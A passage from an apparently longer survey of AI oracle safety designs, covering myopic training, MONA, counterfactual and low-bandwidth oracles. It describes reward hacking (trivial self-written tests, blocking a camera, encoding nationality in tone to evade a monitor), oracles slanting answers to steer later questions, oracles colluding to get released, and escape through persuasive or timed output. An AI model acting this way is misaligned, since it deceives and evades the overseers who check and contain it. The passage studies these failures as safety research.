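The theorem also doesn't specify the episode from which the agent is safe, so operators couldn't tell from the proof whether they had reached it. The result is most useful for showing what a designer must get right besides the reward, because an agent that wrongly believes its reward depends on events outside the room can still be dangerous.

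### When selection undoes myopia

Cohen and colleagues assume a single agent that nobody replaces. In Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, an outer training loop that copied the most successful learners produced cooperation even when *g* was 0.

These learners had all three kinds of myopia, but they still gave up immediate reward for later reward. They observed nothing before each move, not even their own previous move. Each learner's strategy was a single adjustable number that set its chance of defecting, so it could not remember past rounds or reason about later ones. Each reward covered only one round.

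The payoffs show how this could happen. A learner that always defects earns −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. The outer loop compares the learners' rewards on the last step of an interval. By then the habitual cooperators are ahead, so it copies them and their habit of cooperating. Larger populations made this more likely because they contained more unusual learners to copy, and shorter intervals because they gave the loop more chances to copy them.

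Cooperation also appeared when the loop selected learners after every step, even though it then could not compare their results over a longer period. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection favored cooperators because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step and is collecting the benefit. To test whether this correlation was the cause, they replaced selection with an outer loop that adjusted each learner to increase its total reward over an interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

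They also tested the correlation without any outer loop, using Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of what each move earns and usually picks the move with the higher estimate. They set *g* to 0 and made the learner choose at random 10% of the time. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. The two estimates stayed close together because the learner mostly defected during stretches when it was already defecting and earning −0.5, and mostly cooperated during stretches when it was earning 0. An oracle that learned during a long series of consultations might make the same mistake. If its slanted answers tended to occur in periods of easy questions, it could come to rate slanting highly without giving any weight to the next question.

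Ord's reset would prevent an oracle from learning this way while in use by erasing the estimates after each answer. It would not stop a company from comparing versions of its oracle over many consultations and keeping the most successful one.

### Swapping the learners around

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. They run several learners in as many copies of the environment and move every learner to a different copy at each step. If there are more learners than steps between selections, no learner returns to the same copy before the next selection. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to the next learner in that copy and raises a competitor's score.

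With oracles, this would mean ten ministries share ten oracles and rotate them after each question. If an oracle slanted its answer to make the next question easier, a rival oracle would get that question.

Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen with ordinary training in both the prisoner's dilemma and the prediction test. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping did not work well in the simulated news recommender.

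The method also relies on two conditions that real oracles might not meet. Krueger and colleagues assume that the copies of the environment don't influence each other, but ministries read the same news and talk to one another. The oracles must also compete with each other. If they value the scores of systems like themselves, giving an easy question to another oracle is as good as keeping it, so the method has the same weakness as Ord's reset. Swapping would also be useless if a company judged all ten oracles by their combined results.

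### Rewarding approval in place of results

A system that values only its current answer might give correct but short-sighted advice. Farquhar and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, try to avoid this with a training method called MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each step, the system chooses the action with the highest value of

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The system never receives credit for rewards that arrive at later steps, so any planning has to come from the overseer's estimate.

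The method addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which a system combines several steps to get a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. One of the team's three experiments closely resembles question steering. The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash read a programming problem and wrote ten tests for a solution. It then wrote a program, and its reward depended on how many of its own tests the program passed, so its first answer in effect set the difficulty of its second question. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered.

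With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then simple programs that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. The two methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether success at programming counted in favour of the earlier choice of tests. The result held across ten runs of each method. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, and they think this subtly affected how it learned.

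In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English teacher's with suspicion. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the decisions changed. With MONA, the decisions stayed the same, and the model did roughly as well as is possible without using nationality.

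In the third experiment, Camera Dropbox, an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a small grid. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent trained with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. An agent that looked one step ahead, guided by approval, pushed in a single box as intended.

### Whose foresight is it?

Approval can reintroduce concern for later questions. Suppose the ministry's overseer estimates how well the oracle will score on its next question, and so adds 0.5 to the honest answer and 1 to the slanted one, for totals of 1.5 and 1.9. An oracle that counts its next reward in full would have the same totals. If the overseer instead estimates the benefit to the ministry, the honest answer might gain 0.8 for its warning about the bank and the slanted one only 0.2, for totals of 1.8 and 1.1. The concern is the overseer's,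 so the oracle's behaviour depends on what the overseer values and can predict.

A theorem in the same paper shows that if approval equals the exact future reward under the best possible strategy, a system trained with MONA learns a strategy that is optimal over the whole sequence of steps. Farquhar and colleagues offer this as proof that the method need not sacrifice performance. But if the reward is flawed, the optimal strategy may include the hack, and approval based on a perfect forecast of that reward would then teach the system the behavior MONA is meant to prevent. MONA's protection comes from an overseer who approves only plans that make sense to people.

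Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated part of this in the loan experiment by replacing the overseer's judgment with the results of letting a fixed copy of the model finish each case. The model being trained soon learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the fixed copy responded to that tone. The researchers conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its observed consequences. They warn that even a prediction market could fail this test, because traders who noticed the hidden signal would predict a high reward without reporting the problem.

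The ministry's overseer should therefore approve or reject each answer before seeing what officials ask next. But if developers retrained the overseer every month on how past answers had turned out, its judgments would gradually come to reflect how those answers affected later questions.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the system's incentive to control later states and rewards, but the system still has an incentive to control its current approval, for instance by making a human rater expect good results. A single flattering answer can do that, and they say MONA can't prevent it. Removing an incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. They cite a 2020 argument by the researcher Richard Ngo that a system could learn to pursue goals of its own that its training never directly rewarded.

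Shortening the horizon doesn't reliably improve matters. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total of 91, the best possible, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. A short-sighted system could similarly take the first step of a longer hack by accident, though they consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search for one.

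### Building an overseer

Most of these experiments used approval that the researchers could specify easily. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested what happens when an overseer has to learn what to approve. In the original team's released data for a neural-network version of the task, ordinary training led to reward hacking 91.5% of the time, while MONA with exact approval led to no reward hacking and produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced exact approval with two simple learned classifiers, one estimating the probability of the intended behaviour and the other the probability of the hack, and used the difference between the estimates as the reward.

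The best run with a learned overseer also produced no hacking, but it produced the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. Heath interprets this cautiously, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The runs lasted only 768 to 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back. Heath's classifiers also had to learn what the hack looks like, so they lose MONA's main advantage, which is that the overseer can prevent bad behaviour without recognising it.

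Even a good overseer would limit what the system can discover. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so MONA would have had difficulty learning it. An oracle trained with MONA would also have trouble learning to give advice whose value nobody could see beforehand.

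The team doesn't recommend MONA for current systems, which it considers weak enough for developers to catch and correct most hacks. Some developers are deliberately lengthening their systems' horizons. *Marathoner* (2026) describes training agents for very long tasks, with a bonus of 0.5 when a language model judges that the agent did something highly valuable late in the run.

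## The counterfactual oracle, which answers as if nobody will read it

Even an oracle that cares only about one answer can gain from a self-confirming forecast, because people read the forecast before anyone scores it. The counterfactual oracle avoids this problem by earning a reward only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer. The idea developed from a thought experiment about explosives.

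### From explosives to answers

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI whose goals its makers don't fully understand. A person with a finger on a detonator is ready to destroy the AI at the first hint of betrayal. A capable AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before it betrayed anyone. Armstrong looked for a way to make the AI indifferent to the explosion, so that it would leave all three alone.

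His method uses a random event, such as a quantum measurement, to decide whether the explosives go off. The programmer compares the possible worlds that share the same history up to the measurement. If the AI's utility averages 10 in the worlds where the explosives fail and 2 in the worlds where they go off, the programmer adds 8 to the utility of every world with an explosion, which makes the averages equal. Armstrong proves that the probability of an explosion then has no effect on the AI's decisions before the measurement. The programmer can set that probability close to 1, and the AI will still plan as if the explosives were going to fail. The programmer needs access to the AI's utility function but doesn't need to understand it.

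Indifference to one event leaves the AI's other motives in place. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* argued that the AI would still hide its intentions, because the observer might have other ways to stop it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a problem with a naive version of the method for shutdown buttons. If the reward for shutting down equals the reward the system expects once it has reached the button, the system may still have a reason to avoid the button.

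The LessWrong discussion also contains an early sketch of the oracle. Armstrong suggested passing an oracle's answers through a quantum process with a tiny chance of deleting them before anyone saw them, and making the oracle indifferent to the consequences of its answers. A commenter had pointed out that changing an AI's beliefs would have the same effect as changing its utility. Armstrong preferred to change the utility, because an oracle that was certain its answers would be deleted would later find that something it considered impossible had happened.

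Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, prove that the two approaches produce the same behaviour. They compare two gamblers. One is certain that a coin will land tails, so it will bet against heads at any odds. The other has accurate beliefs but gets a fixed reward if the coin lands heads, whatever it has bet. It accepts the same bets, because they affect its reward only if the coin lands tails. More generally, an agent that gets a constant reward whenever some event happens will act as if the event were impossible. This holds only if the event is "unriggable", meaning that nothing the agent does can change its probability.

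One of their examples closely resembles question steering. A robot at a concert decides who gets an over-18 wristband, and later earns a point for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. People check the age of 1% of guests, correct any mistakes and penalise the robot for them. The robot expects about 0.50 points per guest if it gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone, so it gives them to everyone and creates more customers for itself. If its reward instead counts only the guests whom people check, a wrong wristband brings a penalty and no sale, so the robot gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough.

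### The protocol

Armstrong and O'Rourke use the same method to try to make an oracle behave as if nobody would read its answer. A consultation has five steps.

1. The operator asks for the value of some measurable quantity F, such as next year's growth rate, and specifies where the true figure will come from.
2. The oracle produces its answer, o, which nobody can see yet.
3. A random device decides whether to hide the answer for good. This is an erasure event, E. Its probability might be 1%.
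4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true figure, and rewards the oracle under a proper scoring rule. The episode then ends.

The oracle has to answer before the device acts. If it could predict that people would read its answer, it would expect a reward of 0 whatever it wrote and would have no reason to be accurate.

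### Why the oracle reports the unread outcome

The reward is I × S(F, o), where S is the scoring rule and I equals 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is therefore the probability of an erasure multiplied by the expected score given an erasure. Under the squared-error rule, this is

−P(E) × [variance of F given E + (o − expected value of F given E)²]

After an erasure nobody reads o, so o can't affect F, and the guarantee behind proper scoring rules holds again. The oracle does best by reporting the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. It would gain no reward by persuading the operator to release it, since it has already received a reward of 0 by the time the operator reads the answer.

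P(E) multiplies the whole expression, so as long as it isn't zero, it doesn't change which answer is best, but it does change how much the oracle gains from accuracy. For the quantity equally likely to be 0 or 10, forecasting 8 instead of 5 adds 9 to the expected squared error, but at an erasure rate of 1% this lowers the oracle's expected reward by only 0.09. Suppose faulty training had also left it with a small motive to influence its readers, worth 0.1 whenever people read the false forecast. The expected gain from that motive would be 0.099, so the oracle would give the false forecast. Making erasures rarer makes the oracle more useful, but it also allows a weaker motive to outweigh the reward for accuracy.

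As with a reuse ban, the scoring rule determines whether the oracle would want an erasure. Under the squared-error rule, an honest forecast of that quantity scores less than the 0 the oracle gets without an erasure, so the oracle would block erasures if it could. With F² added to the rule, the same forecast scores more than 0, so the oracle would try to cause erasures. Neither preference matters if the oracle cannot influence the random device. In 2010 Armstrong recommended a quantum measurement partly because its probability stays constant.

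### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small counterfactual oracle, a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, to forecast a company's profit given which of 26 fictional companies it was. When the forecast was erased, the companies' profits were 25, 24 and so on down to 0. When people could read the forecast, each profit was 70% of this baseline plus 60% of the forecast, the self-confirming rule from the earlier example. The network learned only from rounds in which its forecast was erased.

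For the company with a baseline of 6, profit after an erasure is always 6, so the network learns to forecast 6. When people read that forecast, the profit becomes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, and the forecast is 1.8 too low. The network doesn't learn the self-confirming forecast of 10.5 because only erasures affect the reward, and after an erasure that forecast would be 4.5 too high, with a squared error of 20.25.

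In the researchers' plot, the average squared error fell to zero after erasures but not for published forecasts. The profit rule gives a rough estimate of where the error for published forecasts should settle. If an oracle always forecasts the baseline, profits will be 30% higher than its published forecasts. The largest company will make 32.5 after a forecast of 25, an error of 7.5, while the error for the smallest company will be zero. If people ask about all the companies equally often, the average squared error is about 19.

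More training wouldn't close this gap, because the oracle is correctly answering a question about a different situation. A reader who knew the profit rule could work out that a forecast of 6 means a profit of 7.8. But publishing the corrected figure would raise the profit to 8.88, and repeated corrections would move the forecast towards 10.5, the self-confirming forecast the design was supposed to avoid.

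Sometimes the reader needs to know what would happen if nobody read the forecast. A ministry deciding whether to rescue a bank, for example, is better served by a forecast of what will happen without a warning than by one that already includes the ministry's response. If the oracle predicts that the bank will fail and the ministry rescues it, the prediction turns out wrong because the ministry acted on it.

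The experiment shows which outcome the reward teaches a network to predict. It doesn't test manipulation, because this network had no representation of its readers and could not have tried to persuade them. The horizontal axis counts only erasures, so it doesn't show how many questions the training would need in total. At an erasure rate of 1%, collecting 500 erasures would take about 50,000 questions.

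### What happens to the next question

In the ministry example, slanting the first answer cost the oracle 0.1 and gained it 0.5 on the second question. Suppose the operator adds a 1% chance of erasure to each question, but the oracle still adds up its rewards over both, with weight *g* on the second. Slanting now costs 0.1 only if the device erases the first answer. It gains 0.5 only if the ministry reads the first answer and the device erases the second. After dividing both sides by the common 1%, slanting is worthwhile when

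0.99 × 0.5*g* > 0.1

or when *g* exceeds about 0.202. Without erasures the threshold was 0.2, so erasures alone give the next question almost no protection.

The incentive to steer disappears only if *g* is zero, meaning that the oracle values nothing after the current episode. The episode stays open to wait for the outcome only when the answer has been erased and nobody will read it. Otherwise, it ends before anyone reads the answer. An oracle that values only the current episode therefore has no reason to choose an answer for its effect on the next question, even if the outcome takes a year to arrive.

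The answer still affects which questions people ask next. If the growth forecast mentions a weak bank, the ministry will ask about the bank. The oracle's answer to that question will describe a world in which officials have read the growth forecast but not the forecast about the bank. Over many consultations, each answer leaves out only its own influence, and the influence of earlier answers builds up as it would with any adviser.

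The operator can reduce this by asking several questions at once. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow any number of questions to share one erasure event, and the reward is the sum of the scores. The oracle writes all the answers before anyone reads them, so no answer can change what the others are about. But the ministry can't ask a follow-up question without starting a new episode.

### Why nobody may ask again

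The design includes a narrow reuse ban: after an erasure, the operator must not put the same question to a second oracle. The first oracle forecasts what will happen if nobody reads its answer, so if the ministry responds to an erasure by consulting a second oracle and publishing the result, the first oracle's forecast has to include the effect of that publication.

Suppose the ministry allows itself one more attempt at a forecast for the company with a baseline of 6. Because there will be no third attempt, the second oracle forecasts 6. If the first answer is erased, there is therefore a 99% chance that people read a forecast of 6, which makes the profit 7.8, and a 1% chance that they read nothing, which leaves it at 6. The first oracle's best forecast is then 7.782. This is too high if people read no forecast at all, and too low if they read this one, because the profit would then be about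 8.87.

If the ministry keeps asking identical oracles until it gets an answer, somebody eventually reads a forecast, and the profit responds to it. Each oracle's best forecast *o* must then satisfy

*o* = 4.2 + 0.6*o*

and the solution is 10.5. Unlimited retries therefore bring back exactly the self-confirming forecast, even though every oracle earns its reward only when nobody reads its answer.

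A promise not to ask again isn't enough, because the oracle predicts what the ministry will actually do. If officials would break the ban in an emergency, that possibility also distorts the answers they read on ordinary days. They will be tempted fairly often, since a ministry that asks 100 questions a year, each with a 1% chance of erasure, has a 63% chance of losing at least one answer, perhaps the one it most needs.

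The ban also has to cover other people's oracles. Suppose two banks each run a counterfactual oracle with its own random device, and both ask about this company. When one device erases a forecast, the other bank's forecast is usually still public. If the profit responds to whichever forecast is available, the best forecast for both oracles is about 10.4. The banks could solve this by sharing one random device that erases both answers together, but they would have to know about each other and agree to it.

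### Assuming that every later answer goes unread

One reader of the proposal asked Armstrong why the oracle shouldn't assume that people would ignore all its future answers as well as the current one. The operator would then not need to forbid a second attempt, because the oracle would assume that nobody would read the second answer either.

Armstrong replied that this would base every answer on an extremely unlikely world. At an erasure rate of 1%, five erasures in a row have a probability of 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. He expected that a questioner who had gone unanswered that many times would be very frustrated and might behave strangely. A ministry in that position might dismiss the operator or investigate sabotage, and the oracle's growth forecast would have to account for this. Armstrong thought it better to reduce repeated questions than to accommodate them.

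There is also the practical difficulty that nobody could train or test the oracle on a chosen group of five consecutive erasures. The operator can check forecasts about a single erasure, because single erasures happen. But an operator who asked a thousand questions a day would wait about 27,000 years, on average, for the chosen group of five.

### Messages from a hostile AI

In *Contest* (2019), Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to put to such oracles. One entrant proposed that the questioners promise to wait a week if the oracle's answer stays hidden, then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. The oracle's task is to predict that message. Usually the questioners do read its answer, so they get a prediction of what they would have wanted to tell themselves a week later.

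The entrant saw a danger in extending this. If the world where nobody reads the answer eventually produces a hostile AI, that AI could take over writing the message. An accurate oracle would then predict the hostile AI's text and pass it to people in a world where that AI doesn't exist yet. This could happen even if the oracle has no bad motive and only tries to answer accurately.

A chain of oracles greatly increases the danger. The message written at the end of the first week might include another oracle's prediction for the second week, which might include a prediction for the third, and so on. The entrant worried that a hostile AI could use overlapping predictions to send instructions back across decades, and concluded that people shouldn't use oracles with long answers.

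Another participant thought this too categorical, because the hostile AI would need a reason to make the effort. It exists only in the world where the answer stayed hidden, so its effort would benefit an AI in a world it can never reach. Whether a rational agent would do this depends on its decision theory. The danger therefore isn't certain, but relying on a hostile AI to have a decision theory that rules it out is a poor safeguard.

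Another proposal from the discussion was a waiting period. Whenever an erasure hides an answer from an oracle that predicts *N* days ahead, people stop using oracles for *N* days. The message at the end of the wait then can't contain predictions from further ahead, which breaks the chain. Insurance against erasures could compensate customers for the interruption. The entrant called the waiting period a big improvement because people could use oracles as often as they liked as long as no erasure occurred.

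The downtime depends mostly on how far ahead the oracle forecasts. With one question a day and an erasure rate of 1%, a seven-day oracle would be out of use for about seven days after every hundred questions, and a thirty-day oracle for about thirty. Forecasting annual growth would put the oracle out of use for a year after each erasure. Even with the waiting period, a hostile AI that appears within the *N* days can still write the message.

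### Oracles that cooperate without communicating

A more abstract objection is that oracles might cooperate without communicating. A commenter on *An Oracle standard trick*, a post recommending erasures as a standard precaution, asked whether an oracle used repeatedly might start to cooperate with an identical oracle whose message people were reading. The reply referred to a separate proposal for blocking such trades, but Armstrong later decided that this proposal wouldn't work here and that the objection was serious.

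Oracle A earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, but people may be reading oracle B's answer at that moment. B could use its answer to get people to build an AI that makes A's prediction come true. B loses no reward by doing this, because it earns 0 whenever people read its answer. In return, A could do the same for B when people read A's answer but not B's.

Suppose an honest answer earns 0.9 after an erasure, a perfect one earns 1, and a dangerous message that replaces the answer earns 0 unless the other oracle's message works. If each oracle has a 1% erasure rate, the trade is better than honesty only if the messages have at least a 91% chance of working. That seems hard to reach, since people would have to build the AI before the outcome was due. But if a long answer lets an oracle hide its message in the last few digits and lose only 0.01 in accuracy, a chance of about 9% is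 enough.

An oracle that considers only what its own answer causes has no reason to start such a trade. Its dangerous message has an effect only if somebody reads it, and in that case the oracle gets no reward. Armstrong showed that this defence is incomplete. If B is committed to sending the dangerous message and A can work this out from B's code, A should expect B's message to lead to an AI that rewards A for sending a dangerous message too. A then does best by sending one, even though it considers only what its own answer causes.

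He proposed an oracle that first assumes that it and anything that reasons like it will give a harmless default answer, and works out how other oracles would respond. It then chooses its own best answer as if that choice had no bearing on theirs. The other oracles can't win its cooperation by offering to cooperate, so they have nothing to gain from the trade.

Armstrong acknowledged several weaknesses. Another oracle could still draw the two-stage oracle into the trade by pretending that it will send the dangerous message whatever happens, so the two-stage oracle has to recognise the pretence. It also has to know which oracle it is, and it would redesign itself to reason differently if it had the chance. The defence therefore relies on controlling in detail how the oracle makes decisions, which is a lot to add to a design whose main attraction was that it only required changing the reward.

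### Questions a machine can't score

After an erasure, the reward has to come from an automatic system that the oracle can't manipulate. This is easy to arrange for a published growth figure but difficult for most questions people ask experts. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if, after an erasure, somebody tests the treatment and the result reaches the scoring system. Similarly, a ministry that asks what would happen if it rescued a bank must be prepared to rescue the bank without the oracle's advice.

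*Contest* offers a way to make some of these questions answerable. Suppose a funder wants to choose the best of a million research projects. It promises to fund two teams at random for a year and compare them if the oracle's answer is erased. It then asks which team the oracle expects to outperform the others most consistently. The funder usually gets to read the recommendation, but on average one question in a hundred requires it to pay for a random experiment. That may be reasonable for research grants, but few governments would agree to choose a banking policy at random.

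Automatic scoring also limits what the oracle can predict. An entrant who suggested asking for next year's newspapers noted that the oracle couldn't predict a disaster severe enough to destroy it or its scoring system, because it would then receive no reward. Readers might take the lack of a warning as reassurance.

Another entry proposed scoring the oracle against an answer that a person produces with the oracle's help. After an erasure, the person would answer the original question while consulting the oracle on smaller ones, and a program would compare the person's answer with the oracle's hidden one. This again gives the oracle a way to steer the person, since its answers to the smaller questions can influence the person's final answer. One commenter described an extreme case in which the oracle answers every question with a convincing argument for repeating that argument. The person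 repeats it, so the two answers match and the oracle gets a perfect score.

The entrant considered rewarding the oracle only if the answers to the main question and all the smaller questions were erased. With three smaller questions and an erasure rate of 1%, all four answers would be erased once in 100 million attempts. Another participant pointed out that the person would then have no help from the oracle, so its predictions would be no better than what people could work out unaided.

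Some participants doubted that a good reward would be enough. One rejected the inference that a trained system will not manipulate because manipulation earns no reward, and wanted an argument about what training would select. The company network doesn't settle this, because it was too simple to learn any goal beyond fitting its data. A more capable predictor might do equally well on the erased cases while pursuing a goal that extends beyond them, and the erasures would not make training favor the harmless version.

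### Planning for an imaginary world

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, builds a counterfactual oracle by changing the model a system plans with. The system learns a model of the real world, and its designers specify a second, deliberately different model. The system finds the best action in the second model and then takes that action in the real world. Holtman illustrates the change with a game in which a player adds the numbers on two dice. The altered game differs only in that one die has a six on every face.

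For an oracle, the natural change is to remove the readers. The oracle would choose the answer that scores best in a model where nobody sees it, and people would then read that answer in the real world. The designers specify the model directly, so they don't need to erase a real answer to make the oracle consider going unread. They could even specify that five answers in a row go unread and that the ministry stays calm, which real erasures could not guarantee.

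It is hard to check whether the model of the unread world is accurate. Suppose a company made a profit of 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. Without the forecast, it might have made 6, with the forecast adding 1.8, or it might have made 7.8 anyway. The operator could find out by actually erasing one forecast before anyone read it, provided nothing else about the company had changed. The operator could also learn something by publishing different forecasts and comparing the profits, but some of those forecasts would have to be wrong.

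## Short answers and questions fixed in advance

The counterfactual oracle can write answers of any length because it gets no reward for answers that people read. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, is rewarded for answers that people read, but it has to choose each one from a short list.

### Choosing from a list

The operator lists the answers the oracle may give, leaving out any that might be dangerous. The oracle picks one, and people read it and act on it. A scorer later rewards the oracle for that question alone, so it has no reason to spread a plan across several answers. Unlike with a counterfactual oracle, no answers are erased, so the operator gets a reply every time.

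The protection comes from how few answers there are. If no answer on the list would lead people to release the oracle, it can't pick one that would, however clever it is. With free text, nobody can rule out such an answer. *A BOXED AI*, a LessWrong post by aphyer, estimates that English carries about ten bits per word, where a bit is a choice between two possibilities. A 500-word answer is therefore one of about 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers. Choosing from a list of 1,024 answers takes only ten bits, and a person who spent 30 seconds on each answer could read the whole list in less than nine hours.

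To estimate how many bits would be safe to accept from a superhuman AI, aphyer first asks readers to imagine getting a one-bit answer, "no" and then "yes", and to consider whether either would make them release the machine. For an upper limit, aphyer points to a game in which one player pretends to be a confined AI and tries to talk another into freeing it. In one game the pretend AI succeeded in about 14,000 words, or roughly 140,000 bits. The range from 1 to 140,000 is too wide to guide a designer, and a commenter objected that counting bits is misleading anyway. An AI with 14,000 words of argument might talk its way out, but one limited to 140,000 forecasts of rain probably couldn't.

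Even a very short answer can be unsafe. One entrant in Armstrong's 2019 contest suggested asking a low-bandwidth oracle whether to release another AI that its makers believed to be safe. A one-bit "yes" would then lead to that AI's release.

The list also has to be the only thing the oracle controls. Another commenter on aphyer's post calculated that an AI might in principle convey about 137 bits with a three-bit reply if it could choose exactly when to send it within a single millisecond. In response, aphyer proposed a program that collects the reply and passes it on after exactly ten seconds. If no reply has arrived, the program sends a random one.

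A short list of possible answers can still be useful. A third commenter imagined asking the AI to choose the best of ten candidate vaccines and an interval of 1 to 12 weeks between doses. That makes 120 possible answers, or slightly under seven bits, and a clinical trial would test the choice before anyone relied on it. A more ambitious suggestion from aphyer was to have the AI pick the ten most promising of 200 lines of research, which takes 55 bits. Each answer is a list of ten familiar names, but there are about 22 quadrillion possible lists, so nobody could inspect them all. The operator would need a general argument that no combination is dangerous.

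### Questions whose best answer survives being read

People read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer before the scorer sees the outcome, so the oracle can gain from self-confirming answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving". Roughly, this means that the answer that would earn the highest reward if nobody read it still earns the highest reward when people do, even if reading changes the rewards.

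Questions about earthquakes meet the condition easily, since no forecast can cause or prevent one. A question can also meet it when the answer affects the outcome. Suppose the finance ministry asks which of three regions is the best place to invest, and the oracle's reward is the growth rate of the region it names. Without a forecast, the regions would grow by 4%, 3% and 2%. Publishing the answer attracts investors and adds two percentage points to the named region's growth. The possible rewards become 6%, 5% and 4%, so the oracle still does best by naming the region that would have grown fastest without a forecast.

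If the ministry instead rewards the oracle for naming the region that grows fastest, the condition protects less. Naming the strongest region is still correct, but naming the second-strongest raises that region's growth to 5%, above the strongest region's 4%. Both answers earn the full reward, so the oracle has no reason to prefer the one that would have been true anyway.

A question about which bank will fail this year can break the condition altogether. Suppose that, without a forecast, bank A has a 60% chance of failing and bank B has a 20% chance. If the oracle names A, the ministry rescues it and its chance of failing drops to 5%. If the oracle names B, which is too small for a rescue, depositors withdraw their money and its chance rises to 50%. An oracle that earns a reward only if the named bank fails will name B. The operator may have approved both answers as harmless, but that answer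 makes a fairly healthy bank much more likely to fail.

To know whether a question meets the condition, the operator has to predict how people will respond to each answer. This is easy for questions about earthquakes but hard for most questions about markets or politics. The counterfactual oracle suits those harder questions better, but it describes a world in which nobody read its answer.

### Harmless halves of a dangerous message

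A questioner who needs a longer answer might try to assemble it from short ones. In an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, a question has 1,024 possible answers, and the operator asks one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle has only 32 possible outputs, so the operator has 64 to inspect. But together the oracles can still produce any of the 1,024 answers, and if one of those would persuade people to release both oracles, each can supply its half. As with counterfactual oracles, two similar systems may not need to communicate, because each could work out which message would free them and which half to send.

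Ending each oracle's reward with its own question doesn't prevent this. If the scorer needs both halves to judge either one, neither oracle has received its reward when people read the combined message, so a release at that point can still raise both rewards.

To fix this, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking each part before asking for the next. The operator runs the first oracle, verifies its five bits, rewards it and shuts it down, and only then starts the second. The first oracle gains nothing from a later release, and it fails the check if it sends half of a dangerous message instead of half of the correct answer.

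This works only for questions whose answers can be checked in parts. Suppose one bank has published false accounts, and the ministry oversees 32 regions with 32 banks each. If regional totals reveal a discrepancy, auditors can confirm the region before anyone asks for the name of the bank. A password can't be checked in parts, because a lock accepts or rejects the whole thing without showing which half was wrong.

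### Rules for the questioner

*Thinking inside the box* had already proposed restricting the people who ask the questions. They would ask only narrow questions, publish the list before anyone built the oracle, and require a nine-tenths vote to approve each question.

A narrow question limits what the oracle can bring up. "Will this bank meet its payments on 1 March?" leaves less room for persuasion than "How should we protect the economy?", even if the oracle answers both in free text. Publishing the list of questions before the oracle is built keeps its answers from influencing which questions are chosen, and lets outsiders object before anyone is tempted to use a working machine.

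The vote protects against a reckless or captured minority. If ten people vote, any two can block a question. But the vote protects much less if it is held between answers, because all ten people have then read the same answers, and an oracle that has persuaded one of them may have persuaded nine. The vote works best together with the published list, because the voters then haven't heard from the oracle at all.

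In the ministry example, a fixed list removes the oracle's reason to slant its growth forecast. The slanted forecast helped the oracle because it led the ministry to ask about inflation instead of the bank. If the list puts the bank next regardless, the honest answer has an expected total of 1 + 0.5*g* and the slanted one 0.9 + 0.5*g*, so honesty is better by 0.1 however much the oracle values later rewards.

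Even when the list of questions is fixed, an answer can change the facts that other questions are about. If the slanted growth forecast starts a run on the bank and makes its failure certain, the bank question becomes as easy as the inflation question. The slanted answer is then worth 0.9 + *g*, and slanting is again worthwhile once *g* exceeds 0.2. The operator can reduce this risk by hiding all the answers until the last outcome is known, but the ministry would then get its forecasts too late to use them.

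### Ten questions, chosen in advance or along the way

Suppose the ministry may ask ten yes/no questions. It could fix all ten in advance or choose each one after reading the previous answers (adaptive questioning). Either way, the oracle gives ten bits, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of answers. By this measure, the two procedures are equally restrictive.

They differ in what the answers can do. With a fixed list, the oracle's answers have no effect on which ten questions the ministry asks. With adaptive questions, the first answer selects one of two possible second questions, those lead to four possible third questions, and so on up to 512 possible tenth questions. The total is

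1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023

The ministry asks only ten of these, and the oracle's answers determine which ten.

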